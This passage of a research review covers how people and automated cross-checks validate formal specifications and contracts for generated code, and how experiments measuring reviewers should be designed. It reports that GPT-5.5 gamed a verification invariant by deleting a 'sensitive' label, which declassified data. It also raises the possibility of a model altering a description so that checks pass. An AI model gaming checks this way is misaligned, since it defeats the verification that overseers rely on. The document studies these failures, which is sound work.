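In some tasks, people express what they want better by showing it than by stating it. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025) compared the rules participants stated directly with rules inferred from their demonstrations.

 

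In that study, participants disagreed significantly more often than they agreed that their stated rules captured what they intended. The inferred rules also included significantly more of the 12 intended conditions than the stated rules did. These results are about producing a specification, not approving one.

### When English statements help

In Kaufman and Murali's experiment, English explanations of assertions did not improve accuracy overall, but in Wu and colleagues' study, verified English comments made people better at answering questions about C programs. The second study's set-up helps explain the difference.

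Wu and colleagues had at least 20 crowdworkers answer each question with the comments and at least 20 others answer it without them. The workers had three minutes and earned 50 cents. The researchers included only facts that the checker had verified without relying on other assertions.

Comments improved accuracy on all but two questions, where it was the same with and without them. Participants with comments also took less time overall. They were slower only on the question about printing the parts of a graph, which took them 96 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for those without comments, probably because they had to read the comments.

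Even an accurate comment on a faulty postcondition only restates the fault, and the reader still has to notice it. Wu and colleagues' comments stated facts that a machine had already checked.

Verified comments could also help with validation. A reviewer who reads that a program prints vertices in ascending order can compare this with what they wanted without working it out from the code. Wu and colleagues did not test this, since they asked what the program does, not whether it should do that. Verified comments also don't show which requirements are missing from the list, and the researchers warn that users may take a few verified facts to mean that the whole program is correct.

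The facts were verified only for the reduced programs, whose loops run at most five times. The sorting program, for example, accepts up to 100 numbers, but the check covered only short lists. A fact verified this way may therefore not hold for the original program.

### The forms side by side

The table lists the experiments that compared forms directly. The last column gives the kinds of fault participants could have missed, because a form that makes one kind easy to spot may make another hard to spot.

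| Experiment | What people judged | Compared with | Result | Faults in the material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Strings and access requests | Patterns and policies | 64% to 69% right, against 42% | Too strict and too weak |
| Fakhoury and colleagues | Tests, then programs | Programs alone | 84% right, against 40% | Wrong tests and programs |
| Barnaby and colleagues | Described behaviours | Mostly labelled inputs | 38% more accurate | Ambiguous requests |
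| Kaufman and Murali | Assertions with comments | Assertions alone | No significant gain | Too strict |
| Capture the flag | Rules as text or a tree | Rules as formulas | No significant difference | Too weak or impossible to satisfy |
| Wu and colleagues | Programs with verified facts | Programs alone | Better on 8 of 10 questions | None |

People did not judge a general statement more accurately when it was reworded as a comment or as indented text. They were more accurate when they were asked only what should happen in a particular situation and a program worked out what their answer meant for the candidates. They were also more accurate when a machine had already checked the statement.

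None of these experiments used contracts in a language such as Dafny. PICK can't compare such contracts in general, but a verifier can often show that a contract accepts a particular output. For `common`, the reviewer could see that the contract accepts an empty list for the inputs [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], and say whether it should. This is much easier than judging whether the contract is complete, and an experiment could test whether people do it more accurately.

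### What a set of cases leaves out

Each example is easy to judge but covers only one case. Approving the test in which [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2] give [2, 3] doesn't check what happens with repeated values or lists with nothing in common. PICK makes each case more informative by choosing one on which the candidates disagree, but these cases can't expose a mistake that all the candidates share. If every candidate for a date pattern rejected 29 February, PICK would find no disagreement on that date. Users can add their own cases, and once a single candidate is left, PICK can keep showing strings that the candidate accepts and rejects. But users have to keep looking, and they can't know when they have seen enough.

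*Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) describes FOUNDRY, a tool in which a language model designs the rules that connect parts of an application and a model checker verifies that the design keeps a required invariant. In one application, messages that the system fails to process go into a queue of "dead" messages, and the invariant is that no dead message carries the label "sensitive". In two of three attempts, GPT-5.5 satisfied the invariant by removing the label, so the proof was valid but the design declassified sensitive data.

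A user can express what they want by classifying short sequences of events as acceptable or unacceptable. In one such sequence, a message fails, someone labels it sensitive, and the system tries to process it again. FOUNDRY can propose the sequences, so the user only has to judge them. Cunha tried this on 12 design variants, with three attempts at each. With 10 classified sequences, all three attempts produced the intended design for 5 variants. With 20 sequences, they did so for 9.

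Most failures came from cases that no example covered. In a course-management system, none of the model's proposed sequences had an unregistered user enrolling, so the resulting design forbade this, although the intended design would have registered the user. Other designs followed the examples too closely. With one set of sequences that Cunha wrote by hand, the design handled other dead messages correctly only when there were exactly two in the queue, because the examples had no more than two. Adding a sequence with three messages fixed this.

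Cunha recruited no participants and decided on the intended design of each variant in advance, so these results show what happens when the designer classifies the sequences as well as possible. Ordinary users would also misclassify some.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) also used a simulated user. Its system learns a temporal logic formula, such as one requiring a robot to deliver each object before picking up the next, by asking whether particular runs are acceptable. The simulated user can also give hints in English, such as that a delivery has to follow a pickup. The system found the right formula for all 36 targets when it compared every remaining candidate, even when there were millions. On average it needed fewer than seven questions after an initial ten labelled runs, and correct hints reduced the number of questions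 by up to 16%.

The system needs only about 16 answers to find an exact formula, but it removes every formula that disagrees with any answer, so a single mistake eliminates the right one. If a person had an independent 5% chance of misjudging each run, the chance of getting all 16 right would be 0.95^16, or about 44%. PICK's two-vote rule requires more questions, but one wrong answer doesn't eliminate the right formula.

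People can also choose which cases to look at. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2024) describes a system for examining AI agents that have learned to drive on a simulated highway or play the video game Frogger. The user picks conditions from menus, for example that the car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4. The system translates these into temporal logic and plays matching clips of the agent.

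Amitai and colleagues ran two user studies. In one, participants without a background in logic could understand and write such queries. In the other, people with some knowledge of AI looked for faults in an agent's behaviour, and did better with ASQ-IT than with a fixed selection of clips. Participants judged an agent, not a specification, but the method would suit a reviewer who suspects a particular gap. The highway menus allow 30,000 queries, but an expert chose the conditions they are built from, so users can't ask about situations the expert left out.

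## Can automatic cross-checks between description, contract and code replace some human checking?

PICK and TiCoder make each human decision easier, but a person still has to answer every question. Another approach is to have machines compare the description, contract and code. Suppose one person writes an English description, another a formal contract and a third a program for the same task, and each pair agrees. All three are probably right, because three people are unlikely to make the same mistake by chance. Language models can now do the writing and much of the comparing, so the check takes little human work. But one model often writes all three, and it may make the same mistake in each.

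### How Clover compares the three

*Clover* (Sun, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that uses GPT-4 and the Dafny verifier. Clover takes a description, a contract and code, and checks each pair in both directions. In one of the six checks, Dafny alone tries to prove that the code meets the contract. In each of the other five, Clover gives GPT-4 one item to rebuild another from, then compares the result with the original.

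| GPT-4 sees | GPT-4 writes | How Clover compares it with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | New code | Runs both programs on five inputs |
| Description | New contract | Dafny tries to prove the two contracts equivalent |
| Contract | New description | GPT-4 says whether the two mean the same |
| Description | New code | Runs both programs on five inputs |
| Code | New description | GPT-4 says whether the two mean the same |

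Cross-checks could catch the weak Dafny contract for `common`, which accepts an empty list as the result. Dafny proves that the code meets this contract. But from the description "Return sorted unique common elements for two lists," GPT-4 would probably write a contract that also requires the result to contain every shared element. Dafny could not then prove the two contracts equivalent, and Clover would reject the item because it requires all six checks to pass.

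### How well Clover worked

Sun and colleagues wrote 60 small textbook programs with matching descriptions and contracts, and made four wrong versions of each. They changed the description in the first, weakened the contract in the second, weakened both the description and the contract in the third, and changed the contract and the code together in the fourth. Dafny verified all 240 wrong versions.

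Clover accepted 45 of the 60 correct items (75%) and none of the wrong ones. When each check had ten attempts and needed only one success, it accepted 52 correct items (87%) and again none of the wrong ones. These results are from 2023, and many of the wrongful rejections happened because GPT-4 wrote invalid Dafny, which newer models rarely do. Zero out of 60 is also compatible with Clover wrongly accepting up to about 5% of items with each kind of fault.

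With ten attempts, rebuilding the contract from the description and using Dafny for the comparison exposed all 60 weakened contracts, while comparing the descriptions exposed only 13. GPT-4 detected contradictions between two descriptions but often missed something that one of them left out. That is a serious limitation, because a weak contract leaves something out.

The most convincing result comes from expert-written solutions. Sun and colleagues ran Clover on the 50 that Misu and colleagues had written by hand in Dafny. Seventeen were outside Clover's scope, mostly because they used helper functions. Clover rejected nine of the other 33, and six of those nine had faults. In five, the description contradicted the precondition, and in one the postcondition was far too weak. The 24 that Clover accepted were all correct.

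Clover can also filter a model's own attempts. GPT-4 made 20 attempts to write a contract and code from each of 60 descriptions. At least one attempt was right for 41 of the descriptions. Clover accepted a right answer for 39 of these and never accepted a wrong one, without anyone reading a contract. But Clover requires descriptions precise enough to determine one output for every input, so GPT-4 had little opportunity to misunderstand what the user wanted.

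### Restating the contract in English

Clover's check from contract to description is an example of back-translation. A model restates the contract in English, and a person or another model compares the restatement with the request. The model that restates the contract shouldn't see the request, because a model that has just read "sort a list" may report that the contract describes sorting even if it doesn't.

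Amster and colleagues tested this separation with their tool, claimcheck. One request was to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. The contract required `a` to have at least one element and had this postcondition:

```
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

According to the restatement, the result contains all elements except the last. A second model compared this with the request and reported that the contract removes an element from the wrong end. The mistake is one wrong index in the contract, but it is obvious in the English restatement.

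Their Dafny test set had 180 correct contracts and the 182 items in which description and contract disagree. They reworded 118 of the correct contracts without changing the meaning, so that a model could not score well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of the percentage of correct contracts accepted and the percentage of faulty items rejected. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the comparisons in every row.

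| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| One model sees the request and the contract | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewordings and typical faults | 88.9 |
| One model restates the contract, another compares the two English texts | 93.1 |
| The same, but the restating model also sees the request | 90.1 |
| The same, but the comparing model also sees the contract | 91.7 |

In its best form, claimcheck accepted 91.7% of the correct contracts and rejected 94.5% of the 182 faulty items, missing about 10. It missed more faults when the restating model saw the request, as one would expect if the request influences the restatement.

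The benefit depends on the comparing model. In a version that also showed the contract to the comparing model, the small model GPT-5.6 Luna rose from 69.0 to 87.6. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 95.6 with a single call that included the list and 95.3 with the restatement, so the extra step did not help. For short contracts, a strong model can probably compare the request and the contract directly.

The faults in this test were also artificial. Amster and colleagues cite an earlier study, of a system called Mathesis, that tested back-translation and direct comparison on Lean statements that a model had written and people had labelled by hand. Back-translation scored 0.65 and direct comparison 0.85 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed faults and false alarms. The model was an older one, DeepSeek-V3, but the result is a reason not to assume that back-translation is better on natural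 mistakes.

### Comparing clause by clause

Models can be too lenient or too strict when they compare two English texts. GPT-4 was too lenient in Clover. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) found that models asked whether a restatement was equivalent to the original were too strict, because they reacted too strongly to differences in wording. The paper's system, Monty, instead has a model check whether each clause in either text has a counterpart in the other. The model gives a score between −1 and 1, and Monty averages eight such scores and discards any assertion with an average below 0.6.

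Monty starts from an English statement about a Java method and has a model write five candidate assertions. It scores each candidate and tests it on the code. Because the code may be wrong, Monty keeps both the best candidate that passes the tests and the best that fails them. If both remain plausible, it looks for an input on which they differ and asks the user about it.

A small model, Qwen2.5-Coder, got 75% of 416 ordinary assertions right on its first attempt. With the same model, 91.6% of the assertions that Monty returned were right. The number of right answers rose only from 312 to 315, so almost all the improvement came from Monty withholding an answer in about 70 cases. This still helps reviewers, because a missing assertion is easier to notice than a wrong one. Stronger models gained less. On a subset of 96 tasks, GPT-5.5 went from 88.5% to 95.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 from 90.6% to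 92.6%.

With each of the two models that Liu and colleagues used on the full set, Monty had to ask the user a question on only nine of the 416 tasks. A program with access to the right answer played the user, so these results don't include human mistakes.

### Tests as a filter for contracts

A test can check a contract without running the code. When Dafny verifies a test that calls a method, it uses only the method's contract, not its body. The test's assertion therefore passes only if the contract guarantees the expected result.

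*Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (Faria, Trigo and colleagues, 2026) used such tests on 110 Dafny programs with contracts written by models. One program searches an array for a value and returns its position, or −1 if the value is absent. In one attempt, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a contract with two clauses: if the result is −1, the value is not in the array, and if the result is 0 or more, the value is at that position.

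Dafny verified the code against this contract. But neither clause rules out results below −1, so a method that always returned −2 would satisfy both. One test asserted that searching for 2 in [3, 2, 1, 3] returns 1. Dafny could not prove this from the contract, which exposed the gap.

Claude Opus 4.5 had 165 failed attempts, not counting syntax errors and timeouts. In seven of them, the code verified but the tests failed because postconditions were weak or missing. The tests are valuable in those seven cases because proving the code against its contract would not have caught the problem.

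Ordinary tests of this kind don't expose a contract that guarantees more than the description requires. In another attempt, Claude's contract required the position of the first occurrence, although the description allowed any, and every test passed. To catch this, Faria and colleagues wrote assertions that should fail. In one example, the value 3 occurs at positions 0 and 3, so a correct contract does not guarantee that the answer is 0. If Dafny can prove that it is, the contract is too strong. A similar test calls the method with an input that the precondition should forbid. These negative tests exposed the faults in all four contracts that had passed the ordinary tests but still differed from the expert solutions. Claude corrected all four after seeing the results.

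Even careful tests can miss faults. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, asked 24 models to write complete preconditions and postconditions in Python from English descriptions of 40 tasks. The hand-written tests executed every branch of the reference programs. The researchers then generated about 3,000 more tests, using one tool that searches for varied inputs and another that plants bugs in the program. The added tests exposed 32 wrong postconditions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or 9.6% of those that had passed the hand-written tests. Claude 3.7 is now an old model, but the result also shows a weakness in the hand-written tests.

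Prasetya and colleagues could label thousands of generated tests automatically because they had a trusted program and trusted conditions for each task. A user who asks a model to write the contract has neither. A machine can still generate the inputs, but a person has to decide the right outputs, which people do best when the cases are small.

### When the model has already seen the code

Cross-checks work best if the contract doesn't come from the code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* tested models given both the English requirement and a program that might be wrong. The benchmark had 1,403 C programs, 903 of them wrong, for 500 programming contest problems.

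If a program is wrong, a contract that is faithful to the requirement should make the proof fail. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* reports that each of three models wrote a faithful contract for only about a quarter of the wrong programs. Most of the proofs for the other wrong programs failed too, but for reasons such as a syntax error or a wrong contract.

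With GPT-5.5, 126 of the 500 correct programs and 33 of the 903 wrong ones passed verification. So 21% of the programs that passed were wrong, although the share would be lower in a set with fewer wrong programs. Most of these 33 contracts matched the code instead of the requirement.

Hiding the program from the model can make its contracts harder to verify. When GPT-5.5 saw only the requirement and the function's signature, its contracts verified for 10% of the correct programs, compared with 25% when it also saw the code. A proof needs loop invariants, which depend on how the program works. Clover avoids this problem by treating invariants as part of the code, so the contract consists only of preconditions and postconditions, which a model can write from the description alone.

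On a subset of 557 programs, the researchers also tried HoarePrompt, in which a model reasons in English about the program's state at each step without writing a contract. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 88% of the correct programs and 6% of the wrong ones. The models wrote contracts with their reasoning modes switched off, so current tools probably do better than these figures suggest. Still, a failed proof against a generated contract is very weak evidence that the program is wrong.

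### When all three agree on the wrong meaning

Lahiri uses the request to "remove duplicates" as an example of ambiguity. For the list [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the correct result could be [1, 2, 3, 4], which keeps one copy of the repeated value, or [1, 3, 4], which keeps none.

Suppose that the user wants [1, 3, 4] and the model assumes the other meaning. It writes the description "Return the list with one copy of each value, in order of first appearance." It then writes this code and postcondition:

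```
def remove_duplicates(numbers):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))

assert result == [x for i, x in enumerate(numbers)
    if x not in numbers[:i]]
```

The postcondition requires the result to contain each number that has not appeared earlier in the list, and the code always satisfies it. If a model rebuilds the code from the postcondition or the description, the new program also returns [1, 2, 3, 4]. A restatement of the code or the postcondition matches the description. All six of Clover's checks therefore pass even though the result is wrong.

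How strongly agreement indicates correctness therefore depends on whether the mistakes in description, contract and code are related. Suppose that a model interprets 80% of requests correctly, and that 75% of correct items pass the checks, as in Clover's single run. If the mistakes are mostly unrelated, perhaps 1% of wrong items pass. Out of 1,000 requests, the checks would then accept 600 correct items and 2 wrong ones. If the model instead repeats each misreading in all three, wrong items pass as often as correct ones. The checks would then accept 600 correct items and 150 wrong ones, so 80% of accepted items would be correct, the same as with no check.

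Sun and colleagues include this possibility in their mathematical analysis of a single check. With the terms rearranged, their upper limit on the chance of accepting a mismatched pair is:

```
c0 + (1 - c0) * (1 - p + p * u)
```

Here c0 is the chance that the model's usual reading of one item matches the other, faulty item, u is the chance that an unusual reading matches it, and p is the chance that the model is as consistent as the analysis assumes. Even for a perfectly consistent model (p = 1 and u = 0), the limit is c0. The analysis assumes that c0 is close to zero, but it is close to one when the model misreads an ambiguous request.

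The Clover paper acknowledges that Clover cannot detect an edge case that the description, contract and code all miss, and reports that this did not occur in its experiments. But the experiments could hardly have shown it, because none of the four kinds of incorrect example had the same mistake in all three. The closest kind had a weakened description and a weakened contract, but its code was still correct and helped to expose the fault.

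Repeating a check until it passes can hide an ambiguous request. Suppose a model has to rebuild the contract from the original request, and it takes "remove duplicates" to mean "keep one copy" only 20% of the time. If the contract says to keep one copy, a single attempt would fail 80% of the time, which would be a useful warning. If the check allows ten attempts and needs only one success, it would pass 89% of the time. It would be better to treat disagreement between attempts as a sign of ambiguity and ask the user, as TiCoder does when candidate programs disagree.

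Using different models for the description, contract and code should help, but models can share a misreading. Prasetya and colleagues asked models to find the string with the longest "stutter", which the description defined as a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 both overlooked that digits don't count and treated "11" as a stutter. None of the 24 models solved this task.

Monty's results also suggest that automatic cross-checks are less reliable when a user wants something unusual. Liu and colleagues included 66 assertions that were deliberately wrong about what the code does, to see whether a model would translate them faithfully. Given five attempts at each, Qwen2.5-Coder translated only 19 of them faithfully at least once, which the researchers attribute to a bias towards assertions that look valid. The back-translation check did not make up for this. Only 19% of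 the translations that passed it were right, compared with 80% for ordinary assertions, partly because there were fewer right translations to accept. The model that writes a contract and the model that checks it may both be biased towards the usual behaviour.

### What is left for a person

Automatic cross-checks are most useful when the request is clear but the contract fails to express it, and much weaker when the request itself is flawed.

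| Fault | Automatic check that can expose it | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Contract too weak | Rebuilt contract, restatement, tests | Supply or confirm the expected outputs |
| Contract too strict | Rebuilt contract, restatement, negative tests | Say which results should not be guaranteed |
| Description and contract contradict each other | Any comparison of the two | Decide which one is right |
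| Request has two meanings | Disagreement between attempts, if the model considers both | Choose the meaning |
| Model misreads a clear request the same way throughout | A different model, sometimes | Notice the misreading |
| Requirement that nobody wrote down | None | Think of it |

No comparison of texts can detect the last fault. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that if a specification differs from what the user wants, the missing information is probably not in the description either, since otherwise it would have reached the specification. A better model can't recover a preference that the user never expressed, although it may guess it correctly more often.

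People also have to review the programs that the checks reject. Of the nine expert-written programs that Clover rejected, three were correct, and someone had to read all nine to find out which. A team can avoid this work by sending every rejection back to the model to repair, but then no person chooses whether to change the description, the contract or the code. If the model changes the description to match a faulty contract, the checks will pass.

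Models may already be more reliable than most reviewers at comparing a contract with a clear English request. Claimcheck missed 5.5% of the faulty items, while the programmers who judged Python assertions accepted 51% of the incorrect ones. The items were different, and the programmers compared assertions with code as well as with English, so the gap could be much smaller on the same material. If it is still large, reviewers could reasonably spend less time reading contracts and more time checking the English request and a few outputs, where a shared misreading would show. In the example above, the user would notice the mistake on seeing that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] becomes [1, 2, 3, 4].

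## How should an experiment measure whether people can validate specifications?

How well people seem to check specifications depends partly on the test researchers give them. An accuracy of 60% is better than accepting every specification would achieve if half of them are wrong, but worse if only one in ten is. The table compares the designs of six studies that scored people's judgments against an answer key.

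| Study | Participants | What they judged | Source of the answer key | Wrong items | Running code | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues | 86 Python programmers | 10 postconditions | Tests, then review by three researchers | Half | No tools supplied | $12 |
| Staats and colleagues | 30 students | 84 to 127 invariants | Random tests, then review by three researchers | 17% to 35% | No, paper only | None reported |
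| Honfi and Micskei, 2017 | 54 master's students | 15 generated tests | Faults planted in the code | From three faults per project | Yes, with a debugger | Course credit |
| Siu and colleagues | 62 adults | 30 sets of game rules in temporal logic | Rules of the game | Half | No tools supplied | $5 to $50, by score |
| Fakhoury and colleagues | 15 programmers | Two tests and up to five programs per task | Reference program | Four of five programs | Yes, in their own editor | $15 |
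| Prasad and colleagues | 50 crowdworkers per group | Patterns and policies, or cases that separate them | Researchers' own solutions | Three of four candidates, once all four | No tools supplied | About $5 |

In all six studies, the researchers decided what the right behaviour was. Studies that only collect ratings, such as the one in *SpecSyn*, have no correct answers to compare the ratings with. Ratings show what people like, but a reviewer who overlooks a fault will rate the specification highly.

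### Choices that change the result

Making half of the items wrong is efficient. If 86 people judge ten items each, they make 430 judgements of wrong specifications when half are wrong, but only 86 when one in ten is. But people may behave differently when faults are rare. Siu and colleagues note that their participants had no sense of how often a specification was valid, while users of a real system would have some idea. Someone who has just approved forty good specifications probably reads the next one less carefully. None of the six studies tested this by varying the share of wrong items.

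Researchers have also avoided the question of what the reviewer wants. Staats and colleagues presented their task as regression testing, which checks that a program still behaves as it did before, so students would not have to think about what the program should do. Fakhoury and colleagues fixed each request in advance and encouraged participants to ask questions about it. Prasad and colleagues left out badly worded requests because a request that seemed vague to them might seem clear to a participant. Each choice makes the answer key more reliable but removes the part of validation that only the person who made the request can do.

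The choice of faults matters just as much. Kaufman and colleagues removed trivial postconditions from their material, so nobody could approve a vacuous one. All their wrong items were too restrictive. The invalid items in the capture-the-flag experiment were either impossible to satisfy or too weak. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* has a category for "misled" specifications, which match a faulty program instead of the requirement. An experiment that tells people to assume the code is correct can't include a misled specification, because a specification that matches the code is then correct.

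The tools participants can use change the task. A student with a printout has to imagine a counterexample, while the students in Budapest could run each test and step through it. AI assistants are now the hardest tool to keep out. During a pilot, Prasad and colleagues noticed suspiciously short completion times, which suggested that participants were copying the access policies into another program, so they showed the policies as images. It would be worth running experiments both without assistants, to measure how well people read specifications, and with them, to measure something closer to how people work.

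The difference between students and professionals may matter less than one would expect, since experience did not predict accuracy in studies by Kaufman and colleagues and by Staats and colleagues. However, few specialists have taken part. Siu and colleagues emailed formal methods research groups but still recruited few people who knew the field. Many participants were also volunteers, including the 54 in Budapest, who came from a course of 120.

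Practical limits favor small programs in every experiment. Staats and colleagues shortened two of their classes after a pilot and removed methods that required much linear algebra or calculus. Prasad and colleagues kept their policies short so that people could reasonably read several. In Kaufman and colleagues' pilot, participants lost attention after ten items. Reviewers of large systems have more to read but, unlike these participants, they often know the system well.

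### Separating skill from a lean towards approval

A reviewer can approve a wrong specification because they can't tell it from a right one, or because they approve nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the two causes. As *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience* explains, the theory assumes that each item gives a person an impression of some strength, and that the person says "yes" when the impression is stronger than their personal cut-off.

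Here, the impression is how correct a specification looks, and "yes" means approval. Correct specifications look somewhat better on average than incorrect ones, but the two distributions overlap. The sensitivity, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the averages. A negative c means the person leans towards approval.

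Both come from two approval rates. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. *Mistaking imagination for reality*, a study of visual perception, gives the standard formulas, which in this setting are:

```
d' = z(approval rate, right) - z(approval rate, wrong)
c  = -0.5 * (z(approval rate, right) + z(approval rate, wrong))
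```

Kaufman and colleagues' participants approved 73.9% of the right assertions and 51.0% of the wrong ones:

```
z(0.739) = 0.640
z(0.510) = 0.025

d' = 0.640 - 0.025 = 0.62
c  = -0.5 * (0.640 + 0.025) = -0.33
```

A d' of 0 would mean that people couldn't distinguish right assertions from wrong ones, and a d' of 2 would let an unbiased reviewer judge 84% of them correctly. At 0.62, right and wrong assertions overlap heavily in how correct they seem. The reviewers' cut-off for accepting an assertion is almost exactly at the average for wrong assertions, so about half of the wrong ones pass.

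Accuracy does not reveal this bias. The table shows three reviewers with the same d' of 0.62 and different cut-offs. The top row uses the rates from the experiment, and the other two rows are calculated from the theory.

| Reviewer | c | Right ones approved | Wrong ones approved | Accuracy if half are wrong | Accuracy if one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans towards approval | −0.33 | 74% | 51% | 61% | 71% |
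| No lean | 0 | 62% | 38% | 62% | 62% |
| Leans towards rejection | 0.33 | 49% | 26% | 61% | 51% |

When half the assertions are wrong, all three reviewers score about the same, although one approves twice as many wrong assertions as another. When wrong assertions are rare, the reviewer who catches the most of them scores worst, and someone who approved everything without reading it would score 90%.

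Other single-number summaries have similar problems. Honfi and Micskei used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth. More than half of the students who judged the Bitcoin tests caught every test that recorded a fault, but the median coefficient was only about 0.55 because students also rejected correct tests. The coefficient also depends on the proportion of items that are wrong, although Honfi and Micskei describe it as independent of the numbers of right and wrong items. Kaufman and colleagues' approval rates would give 0.24 if half of the assertions were wrong and 0.15 if one in ten were.

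The best cut-off depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Siu and colleagues paid the same for every right answer, but "valid" was right for half of the items, and the two kinds of "invalid" made up the other half. An unsure participant therefore earned most by answering "valid", which may explain part of the lean towards it. In real projects, approving a wrong specification often does more harm than rejecting a correct one, which should make reviewers stricter. Siu and colleagues suggest testing penalties for mistakes, because people tend to react more strongly to losses than to gains.

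The d' of 0.62 is approximate because it pools many people and assertions, and pooling can understate how well each person tells right specifications from wrong ones. Suppose two reviewers each have a d' of 1, but the first has a criterion of −1 and the second a criterion of 1. The first approves 93% of the right specifications and 69% of the wrong ones, and the second approves 31% and 7%. Their average rates are 62% and 38%, which give a d' of only 0.62.

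Researchers usually calculate both measures for each participant, as in *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*. This works poorly when each person judges only about five right and five wrong items, because some people will approve all five right ones, and z of 100% is infinite. *Mistaking imagination for reality* adds 0.5 to the count in such cases, but with only five items this correction would noticeably change the result. Estimating everyone's results together in one model works better.

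### Allowing for different people and items

Suppose that one participant approves everything without reading it. Counting that person's ten answers as ten independent pieces of evidence makes the result look more certain than it is. The same is true of an assertion that fools nearly everyone. A mixed-effects model allows for this by giving each person and each item an adjustment:

```
log-odds of a right answer = overall level
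                           + effect of the condition
                           + adjustment for this person
                           + adjustment for this item
```

The model estimates how much the adjustments vary, and a condition counts as significant only if its effect is larger than that variation would explain. Kaufman and colleagues used such a model, so their result is better evidence about other similar programmers and assertions than a simple count of right answers would be.

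Siu and colleagues report that familiarity with formal methods predicted accuracy (p < 0.001) in a regression that did not adjust for individual participants. When they compared familiarity with each person's total score, p was 0.019. Part of the difference probably arises because the regression treated 1,860 answers from 62 people as independent.

Adjusting for items matters because assertions differ so much. In Kaufman and colleagues' data, d' is about 1.6 for `any_int` and close to 0 for both `common` and `match_parens`. The criterion is about −1.35 for `common`, where people approved nearly everything, and about 0.92 for `match_parens`, where they rejected nearly everything. These figures are rough because few people judged each assertion, but a single average clearly describes none of the three functions well.

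Staats and colleagues found that invariants varied gradually in difficulty, although they had expected each to be either easy for everyone or hard for everyone. No group had more than six invariants of one kind that everyone misjudged. An experiment therefore needs many items. Fakhoury and colleagues adjusted for both participants and tasks, but they had only three tasks, too few to show how much tasks vary.

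### Confidence, attention and advance planning

People are well calibrated if they are right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Most of these studies can't measure calibration properly because participants rated their confidence on a scale such as 0 to 5, and a 4 has no exact meaning as a probability. The ratings can still show whether confidence rises with accuracy. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, programmers who had tests to mark were right more than twice as often as those without, but average confidence rose only from 13.5 to 15.9 out of 20. Asking for a percentage would let researchers compare confidence with accuracy directly.

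Attention checks are questions that anyone who reads the instructions can answer, such as the three that Kaufman and colleagues used. Excluding people who fail them removes careless answers that pull d' towards zero, but it may also leave a sample that is more careful than ordinary reviewers. Researchers should therefore report results with and without the exclusions. Prasad and colleagues instead looked at completion times and written answers, and asked participants to explain each judgement that differed from the answer key.

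Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting data. Kaufman and colleagues did this only for the effect of comments, so the gap between right and wrong assertions is a clear hypothesis for a new study to preregister. That study should also fix its exclusion rules in advance, because choosing them after seeing the data can change the result.

### An experiment with weak specifications and people's own intent

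Nobody seems to have measured how often programmers approve weak or vacuous specifications of something they themselves want. An experiment could measure this mostly with methods researchers have already tried.

Each participant would start with a deliberately ambiguous request, such as "return the elements that two lists share". The researchers would write a program beforehand for each plausible reading, for example with or without repeats, and sorted or in the order of the first list. The participant would then judge small cases on which the programs disagree, such as whether [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] should give [1] or [1, 1]. As in PICK, two votes against a program would eliminate it, and the last one left would represent what that participant wants. The researchers would choose the cases by hand because PICK can't compare Python programs.

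A few more cases at the end would show whether participants still wanted the same thing. Some people would contradict themselves or give answers that rule out every program. The researchers should report how often this happens and not assign those people the closest interpretation.

The remaining program provides a separate answer key for each participant. The researchers should check every specification against it with generated as well as hand-written tests, as Prasetya and colleagues did. For someone who wants sorted results without repeats, the items might be:

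| Kind | Postcondition | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | `set(ret) == set(l1) & set(l2) and ret == sorted(set(ret))` | None |
| Over-restrictive | The same, with `and len(ret) > 0` | Rejects [] when the lists share nothing |
| Weak | `all(v in l1 and v in l2 for v in ret) and ret == sorted(set(ret))` | Accepts [] when the lists share values |
| Vacuous | `len(l1) > 0 or all(v in ret for v in l1 if v in l2)` | Accepts every output |

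The vacuous postcondition is always true, although it looks like a check on an edge case. Its left half is true if `l1` has elements, and its right half has nothing to check if `l1` is empty. Where available, mistakes written by models would make better items than invented ones. For example, the failed attempts in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* include both weak and over-restrictive contracts for the same program.

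Some items should match one reading of the request but not another. For example, the postcondition `ret == sorted(v for v in l1 if v in l2)` keeps repeats from the first list, so it is right for participants who want repeats and wrong for those who don't. Both groups would read the same text, so its difficulty could not explain a difference in approval. The groups might still differ in other ways, because participants choose their own reading.

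The researchers would tell participants that a model will write the code and that the specification will be the only check on it. Otherwise, someone could reasonably approve a weak postcondition as one check among several. Participants would approve or reject each specification and give their confidence as a percentage. Anyone who rejects a specification would also give an input and output that show the fault, so that the researchers can tell real discoveries from lucky guesses.

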